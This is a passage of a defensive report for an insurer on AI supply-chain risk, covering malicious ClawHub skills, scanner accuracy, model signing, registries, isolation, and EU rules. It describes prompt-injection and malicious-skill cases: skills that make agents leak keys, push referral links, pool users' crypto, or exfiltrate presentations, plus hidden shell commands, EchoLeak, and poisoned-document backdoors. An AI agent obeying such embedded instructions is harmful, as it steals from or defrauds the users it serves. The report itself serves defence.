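On Windows this was an archive containing malware that recorded keystrokes. The archive was password-protected, so antivirus programs couldn't look inside it. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and run it. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

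About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others were advertised as tools to summarise YouTube videos, connect to Google Workspace or update software, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. The six skills outside the campaign included a fake weather tool that sent the agent's stored keys to an external address.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of those listed. Those figures imply a registry of about 5,900 skills, fewer than ClawHub had by mid-February.

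ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approves skills with a clean result, adds a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scan daily. The maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

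### Harm in plain language

Unit 42, whose parent company Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, looked at ClawHub again between February and May. It found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler. JFrog had described it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

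The other two harmed people through their instructions. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them.

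An antivirus program has little to look for in such a skill, because "Always use these links" is an ordinary sentence. Whether it harms the user depends on who earns money from the links. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 84.2% of malicious behaviour in skills' instruction files and the rest in code.

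Sometimes a reviewer can spot the harm only by reading a skill's instructions and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations. Its last step tells the agent to run a backup script, which sounds sensible. The script uploads a file to a server, as many legitimate scripts do. Together they send every edited presentation to a stranger. The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, an academic project on attacks of this kind, so the skill may be a researcher's test.

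A skill can also link to further instructions on a website. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June test in which a security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the text behind the link. As with the fake Privacy Filter, pinning a reviewed version wouldn't have helped. Pinning could have helped against the attackers described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these copies was downloaded 1.7 million times.

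### How many skills are malicious?

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk, 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 malicious | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 malicious | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on two other registries | 157 malicious | 0.2% |
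| Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026 | 48,682 on ClawHub | 381 with an accidental flaw | 0.8% |

(Snyk's figures are as Zhao and colleagues cite them.)

Two accounts uploaded 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub. Without those accounts, the count falls to 75, or about one skill in 870. By 15 July ClawHub had removed everything from both accounts, and only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable there.

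Experts also disagree about which skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in isolation, watched what they did and reported that this method was 99.6% precise. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills identified as malicious this way and agreed that 95 were. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 unclear or risky without bad intent. The registries had removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues took as confirmation, but a registry may remove a reported skill just to be safe.

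Accidental flaws matter because an outsider can exploit them by planting text that the agent will read. Li, Guo and colleagues found 1,555 skills that relied on a package version with a publicly known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flaw in only 47 of them. Mistakes in the skills' own code were more dangerous. They confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could end up running as a command, and 21 of the 22 coding flaws they tried to exploit in isolation worked. An insurer that checks only for outdated packages would therefore spend most of its effort on flaws that an agent's input can't reach, and miss the more dangerous ones in the skills' own code.

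### How well the scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged none of the harmless skills but found only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best scanner, which has a coding agent follow a written review procedure, found 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Language models are most useful for detecting malicious skills when the harm is in the wording. On one set of such skills, adding a language model to fixed rules raised the share of malicious skills detected from 7.5% to 96.8% for one scanner and from 11.8% to 64.5% for another.

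Even the best scanner would produce mostly false alarms on a large registry. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, 10,000 skills would include about 95 malicious ones. The scanner would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag about 620 harmless ones, so only about one warning in eight would be correct. NVIDIA's scanner, which ClawHub added in June, advises against installing 45.8% of the registry's skills.

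The scanners also contradict each other. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three kinds of scan that ClawHub displayed in June and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. The best of the three flagged 61% of the skills that two human reviewers judged to need a closer look, and VirusTotal flagged 25%. The reviewers could check only a small sample, and the skills they flagged were not necessarily malicious.

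Clean results from several scanners don't prove that a skill is safe either. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that, in November, the registry skills.sh still listed a skill that installed malware on Windows. The skill had passed three separate security audits.

### A skill for summarising invoices

Suppose a claims handler installs a skill that summarises garage invoices. Its instructions tell the agent to extract the date, repairs and total, then "archive" the invoice by sending it to an outside address. The table compares an agent that has all the handler's rights with one that runs in an isolated environment and receives one invoice at a time.

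| What the skill might reach | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | Read it and send it out | Read it |
| Other claims and medical letters | Everything the handler can open | Nothing |
| Passwords and keys on the computer | Read and copy them | Nothing |
| The internet | Any address | No connection |
| Other programs | Run any command | Run none |
| Email and payments | Act in the handler's name | No access |
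| Other skills and the agent's settings | Change them, so the harm outlasts the skill's removal | No access |
| The summary | Falsify it | Falsify it |

Narrow permissions stop the theft, but the skill can still put a false total in the summary because it is meant to write the summary. If the agent also needs the policy, the insurer can provide an MCP tool that returns that claim's policy and can't search the whole database.

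### Do narrow permissions work in practice?

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, who attacked an agent through 200 skills with suspected flaws. They hid a command in outside text that the agent processed, such as the name of a destination city. The agent could use a shell, a program that runs any typed command. The hidden command ran in 97 cases, nearly always because the agent copied it into the shell, which ran it before the skill started.

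They then repeated those 97 attacks. With the shell, 92 worked again. When they replaced the shell with a tool that starts one named program and treats everything else as plain text, only 10 worked. This required no changes to the skills. However, the agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, and the people who wrote the skills were honest. A malicious skill's own script would still run if the agent started it, so the insurer also has to limit what the script can reach.

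Most users don't set such limits. According to Liu and colleagues, installing a skill typically gives it the user's full rights with little or no confirmation. Narrower permissions would also break some skills. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell use in 58% of the skills they could read and of network use in 57%. They searched for patterns such as web addresses, so these figures probably overstate how many skills need this access. A skill that summarises an invoice needs neither, so an insurer should question one that requests both.

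### Does human approval work?

There is less evidence on whether human approval helps, and the ClawHub cases are discouraging. ClawHavoc relied on people installing malware disguised as prerequisites. They ran it themselves, outside the agent, so a rule that the agent must ask before running a command would not have stopped them. Koi does not say how many people installed it.

An approval request may also leave out information the handler needs to judge it. A handler who sees "Run the backup script?" would probably agree, and someone who reads money-radar's advice can't tell that the publisher earns money from the links. Reading the skill beforehand is more reliable but not enough, since some of the skills Liu and colleagues identified had instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. Few people seem to review skills for others, either. Of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June,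 78% had no stars or user comments.

Requiring approval should work better for a few important actions than for every step. A handler who has to confirm each file the agent opens will soon approve them without checking. But if the agent requests approval only before a payment, and shows the amount and bank account beside the original invoice, the handler has a real chance of noticing a false total.

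## Which defences would have stopped which cases

A malicious package or model may have done its damage long before a handler checks a payment. Five technical defences can act earlier: signatures, bills of materials, an internal registry, isolation and short-lived keys. An internal registry with a waiting period would have stopped more of the cases described earlier than any other defence, because people usually notice malicious releases of popular software within hours. Signing would have stopped two cases but would have done nothing to stop the October attack on LiteLLM.

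### Signing and provenance records

A signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes.
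2. The publisher signs the list, either with a permanent key or with a temporary one tied to an online account.
3. The user's software recalculates the hashes, then checks the list, the signature and the signer's identity.

The third step helps only if the user knows which signer to expect. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, someone who looked for OpenAI's signature on the fake one would have rejected it. The account Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on the fake, but that would have proved only that Open-OSS had published the file.

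Sigstore, a free signing service, provides temporary keys. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it ties each key to a login and records signatures in a public log, so the publisher has no permanent key to lose. The same paper describes SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for provenance records, which list the system that built a file, the instructions that system followed and the other software it used.

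Provenance records could have stopped LiteLLM's March attack. The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, so they could not have supplied a record from LiteLLM's own build system. But users would have had to require one, and after the attack, when LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, it was still planning to add SLSA records, according to Dholakia in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*.

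In October the official release system, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a signature check would only have made users trust it more. A detailed provenance record might have revealed the attack, because the attacker had made the system fetch its code from a different repository. But users would have noticed only if the record named that repository and their software compared it with the usual one.

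A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings, which people often change afterwards. Signing the whole folder would have prevented the attack in that paper, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

### Signed weights and unsigned copies

Many people who run open models use a quantised copy made by a stranger, so the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't apply to the file they load. The person who quantised the model could sign the copy, but a dishonest person could also sign a tampered one. It would be better to repeat the quantisation from the original weights and check that the result is identical to the copy.

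*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation under controlled conditions. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but none recorded how the quantisation program had been compiled. This result was partly inevitable because the GGUF format has no field for compilation details.

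The missing detail matters because compilers handle rounding differently. Some calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If a computer keeps two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02 comes to 1.5 with one rounding and 1.4 with two. Differences like this can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, so two honest people can get different files from the same model.

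Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories. Using only the information on the models' pages, they reproduced one. When they also matched the compiler's rounding and the precision chosen for each tensor, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an Apple one. Changing a single compiler setting gave matching results on both kinds of processor in most tests, and did not measurably worsen the quantised model they checked.

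Without exact reproduction, a checker has to decide whether a difference is innocent. In these tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding, and a targeted change escaped the statistical checks altogether. Even exact reproduction wouldn't reveal the quantisation attack described earlier, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge. In that attack, the original weights are malicious and the person who quantises them is honest, so repeating the quantisation produces the same harmful file.

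### Who signs, and who checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another model hub, has integrated the OpenSSF signing standard. Neither reports what share of models on Hugging Face are signed, though copies uploaded by strangers are a bigger concern there. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but it predates the OpenSSF standard.

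Few users seem to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to manually set up the checks that run when their servers download a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that can stop a server from starting if the model's signature is wrong, but somebody has to install it and mark the servers it should protect.

AI coding assistants increasingly choose and install packages for developers, but they rarely check them first. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested three models with different kinds of evidence about a package, in 192 trials for each kind. The assistants used a signed statement of how the package was built in four trials, a bill of materials in one, and a signed release in none. They also used none of the evidence when it was all offered together. An insurer that wants signatures checked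 should therefore have its installation software reject unsigned files automatically.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first used for ordinary software and now have fields for AI. For the insurer's document scanner, a useful bill would name the model, its exact version, the third party who quantised it and the inference server that runs it. When someone reports a flaw in one of these components, the insurer can search its bills for affected systems.

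Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information is available on Hugging Face. They took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and generated a bill for every one with a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool scores each category i by the share of its fields that contain information, multiplied by a weight:

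score = P × Σ ( fields present(i) / fields in total(i) ) × weight(i)

P is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, made up as follows:

| Category | Weight | Average completeness | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Information about the bill and the model's purpose | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Name, version and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
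| Training data, limitations, risks | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, data and papers | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

Only 39% of the bills listed a training dataset, and 73% listed a licence. The researchers generated the bills themselves, so these figures measure what a tool can extract from the hub. Bills that companies prepare for their own products could be more or less complete.

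The average score understates how useful the bills are for finding affected systems, because that mainly requires a name and a version, which every bill had. The bills are much less useful for deciding whether to trust a model, because the uploader supplies the information in them. The fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, so the tool would probably have given the two models similar bills.

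Erfan and colleagues mention a stronger approach, AIBoMGen, which creates a signed bill of materials during training and includes hashes of the data, so later changes to the bill can be detected. AIBoMGen doesn't prevent poisoning, because the bill would accurately record a dataset that contained 250 poisoned documents.

### An internal registry with a waiting period

An internal registry is a company's own store of approved models and packages. The insurer's computers can install software only from it, and new versions enter in four steps:

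1. The registry downloads an exact version and records its hash.
2. The file waits for a set time, during which others may discover a problem.
3. Staff scan the file, read its template and test the model in the form in which it will run.
4. The registry releases the approved copy, which stays the same until somebody approves another.

The right waiting time depends on how quickly others find an attack:

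| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Apparently under a day | Yes |
| Mir2k's first model | 5 days | No |
| The six earlier repositories by anthfu | About two weeks | No |

Thousands of people install LiteLLM every few minutes, so somebody soon notices if something is wrong with it. Little-known models get less scrutiny, so a wait of two weeks or more would be better for them. Waiting also carries less risk with models, because they rarely need urgent security fixes as a gateway does.

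A waiting period works partly because other users don't wait. If every organisation adopted one, fewer people would run new releases and some attacks would take longer to discover. Security companies would still scan releases on the first day, though, and in March a crash on one developer's computer exposed the malware.

The registry becomes a valuable target, since anyone who can replace a file there can reach every computer that trusts the registry. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a public hub's security controls don't protect a file once a company copies it to its own servers. A signature stays with the file, so the insurer can keep the publisher's signature and add its own after the review.

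The insurer's computers also need to verify that a file came from the registry. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the build records on npm and PyPI show who built a package but not which registry distributed it. If a program can fall back on the public hub when the internal registry lacks a file, it may download a stranger's model with the same name, as in the folder-name mix-up that Checkmarx found.

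### Isolation

Loading a model in isolation means opening it in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. The malicious code in the nullifAI models would still have run there, but it couldn't have contacted the attacker. The fake Privacy Filter's script couldn't have fetched its command.

Once the model is deployed, a firewall blocks outsiders from reaching the inference server, as described for Ollama. Limits on outgoing connections would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending keys out of a gateway server. But the malware also ran on developers' laptops, which are harder to restrict because they have to reach many more addresses.

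A list of permitted addresses can also fail if a service at one of them forwards data elsewhere, as a Microsoft service did in the EchoLeak attack.

### Short-lived and narrow keys

A short-lived key expires on its own, and a narrow one works only for a particular task. If the Amazon credentials stolen through LiteLLM in October had expired after an hour, they would no longer have worked when the attacker tried them, unless malware still on the machine had copied their replacements. LiteLLM's exposed master key still worked in October because someone forgot to revoke it, and automatic expiry protects against that too.

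Restricting credentials protects a supplier more than it protects the supplier's customers, as the case of the unrestricted token in LiteLLM's agent system showed. The insurer can't control a supplier's tokens, but it can give its own applications separate keys with spending limits.

### The five defences and the cases

The table assumes that the organisation using the model or software applies each defence properly, that publishers sign their releases, and that the registry waits three days and tests what it admits. Three of the nine cases have two rows because their two parts gave different results.

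| Case | Signing and provenance | Bill of materials | Internal registry | Isolation | Short-lived, narrow keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| EchoLeak | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Would have limited |
| Safeguards lost in fine-tuning | No effect | No effect | Would have limited | No effect | No effect |
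| Theft of fine-tuning data | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Backdoor from poisoned documents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Would have limited | Would have limited |
| Quantisation attack | No effect | No effect | Would have limited | No effect | No effect |
| Malicious model files | No effect | No effect | Would have limited | Would have limited | Would have limited |
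| Fake Privacy Filter | Would have stopped | No effect | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have limited |
| Exposed Ollama servers | No effect | Would have limited | No effect | Would have stopped | Would have limited |
| LiteLLM, March | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would have limited |
| LiteLLM, October | No effect | Would have limited | Would have stopped | Would have limited | Would have limited |
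| Malicious skills on ClawHub | No effect | No effect | Would have limited | Would have limited | Would have limited |

All five defences combined would have stopped only four of the twelve cases. DeepSeek could have protected its database by closing it to outsiders, but its customers could not have done so. In the theft of fine-tuning data, the publisher can sign the tampered model, a bill of materials will list it correctly, and a review will probably find nothing wrong. The attacker, who looks like a customer, then receives the stolen prompts as ordinary replies. Training only on the answers worked much better, but none of the five defences involves this.

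In the EchoLeak case, narrower access would have left the attacker fewer documents to steal. Isolation and narrow keys restrict a backdoor that makes an agent download a program, but not one that produces gibberish. The marks for fine-tuning and quantisation depend on step 3 of the registry's procedure, because a registry that approved files without testing the finished model would have no effect in those cases.

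A bill of materials stops nothing by itself, but it would have helped people find embedded Ollama servers and copies of LiteLLM that other packages had installed. It is not counted here as a defence against skills, impostors or other malicious models, because employees often download these themselves and nobody adds them to a bill.

The registry would not have stopped the Ollama case because the vulnerable versions were genuine, and a waiting period could have delayed the fix. It would have limited malicious skills but not fully stopped them, because after the review a publisher can still change the web page that a skill reads.

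*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends signed files, isolated loading, bills of materials and repeatable builds against tampered models, and argues that separate defences rarely combine into complete protection. Based on the table, an insurer with little time could start with the registry and isolation. Between them they would have stopped all four of those cases, and neither requires publishers to sign anything.

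### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies recommend many of the same measures. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other partners advised organisations to inspect a downloaded model in a separate secure environment before running it in their normal network, and to confirm its origin with signatures and checksums. In May 2025 CISA and its partners extended this advice to training data, asking organisations to track where data comes from and to sign approved versions.

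In a July 2024 profile for developers of generative AI, the US standards agency NIST recommended verifying the origin and integrity of third-party models, and scanning and testing them before use. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which select and adapt measures from its general catalogue of security controls. The proposal covers five use cases, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. A company that already follows the catalogue could therefore extend its existing controls to AI.

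The NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely preventable. It advised developers to limit what a manipulated model can do. That advice fits the EchoLeak row in the table, where the only defence with any effect reduces what the assistant can reach.

### Who has to act under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

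A common estimate of computing power is six operations per weight for every token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The insurer makes three passes over 5,000 old claims of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 30 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
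| One-third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The insurer's fine-tuning | 30 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The insurer is below the threshold by a factor of about 170,000. Under the guidelines, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for models in the law's "systemic risk" category. The insurer would be far below either. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

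The threshold measures the amount of training, not its effect on security. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and that training would have used far less than one-third of the original computing power. A fine-tuned model below the threshold may therefore still need testing, and the insurer must still follow the AI Act's separate rules on how companies use AI systems.

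The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to companies that sell software and connected devices. They remain responsible for the open-source parts inside their products. The law requires them to:

- check those parts with due care before using them
- report any flaw they find in a part to the people who maintain it
- keep a bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies
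- provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years

They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. As adopted, the law's reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are largely exempt, and foundations that support such projects have lighter duties.

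The insurer is not a manufacturer under this law if it only runs a claims assistant for its own staff, but it could become one by selling software that contains a model. The vendor of its document scanner is already a manufacturer if it sells the product in the EU. That vendor will have to keep a bill of materials but may not have to publish it, and a bill that lists only software dependencies might include the inference server but omit the model's weights. The insurer should therefore ask, in its contract, to see the bill of materials and to have the weights listed in it.
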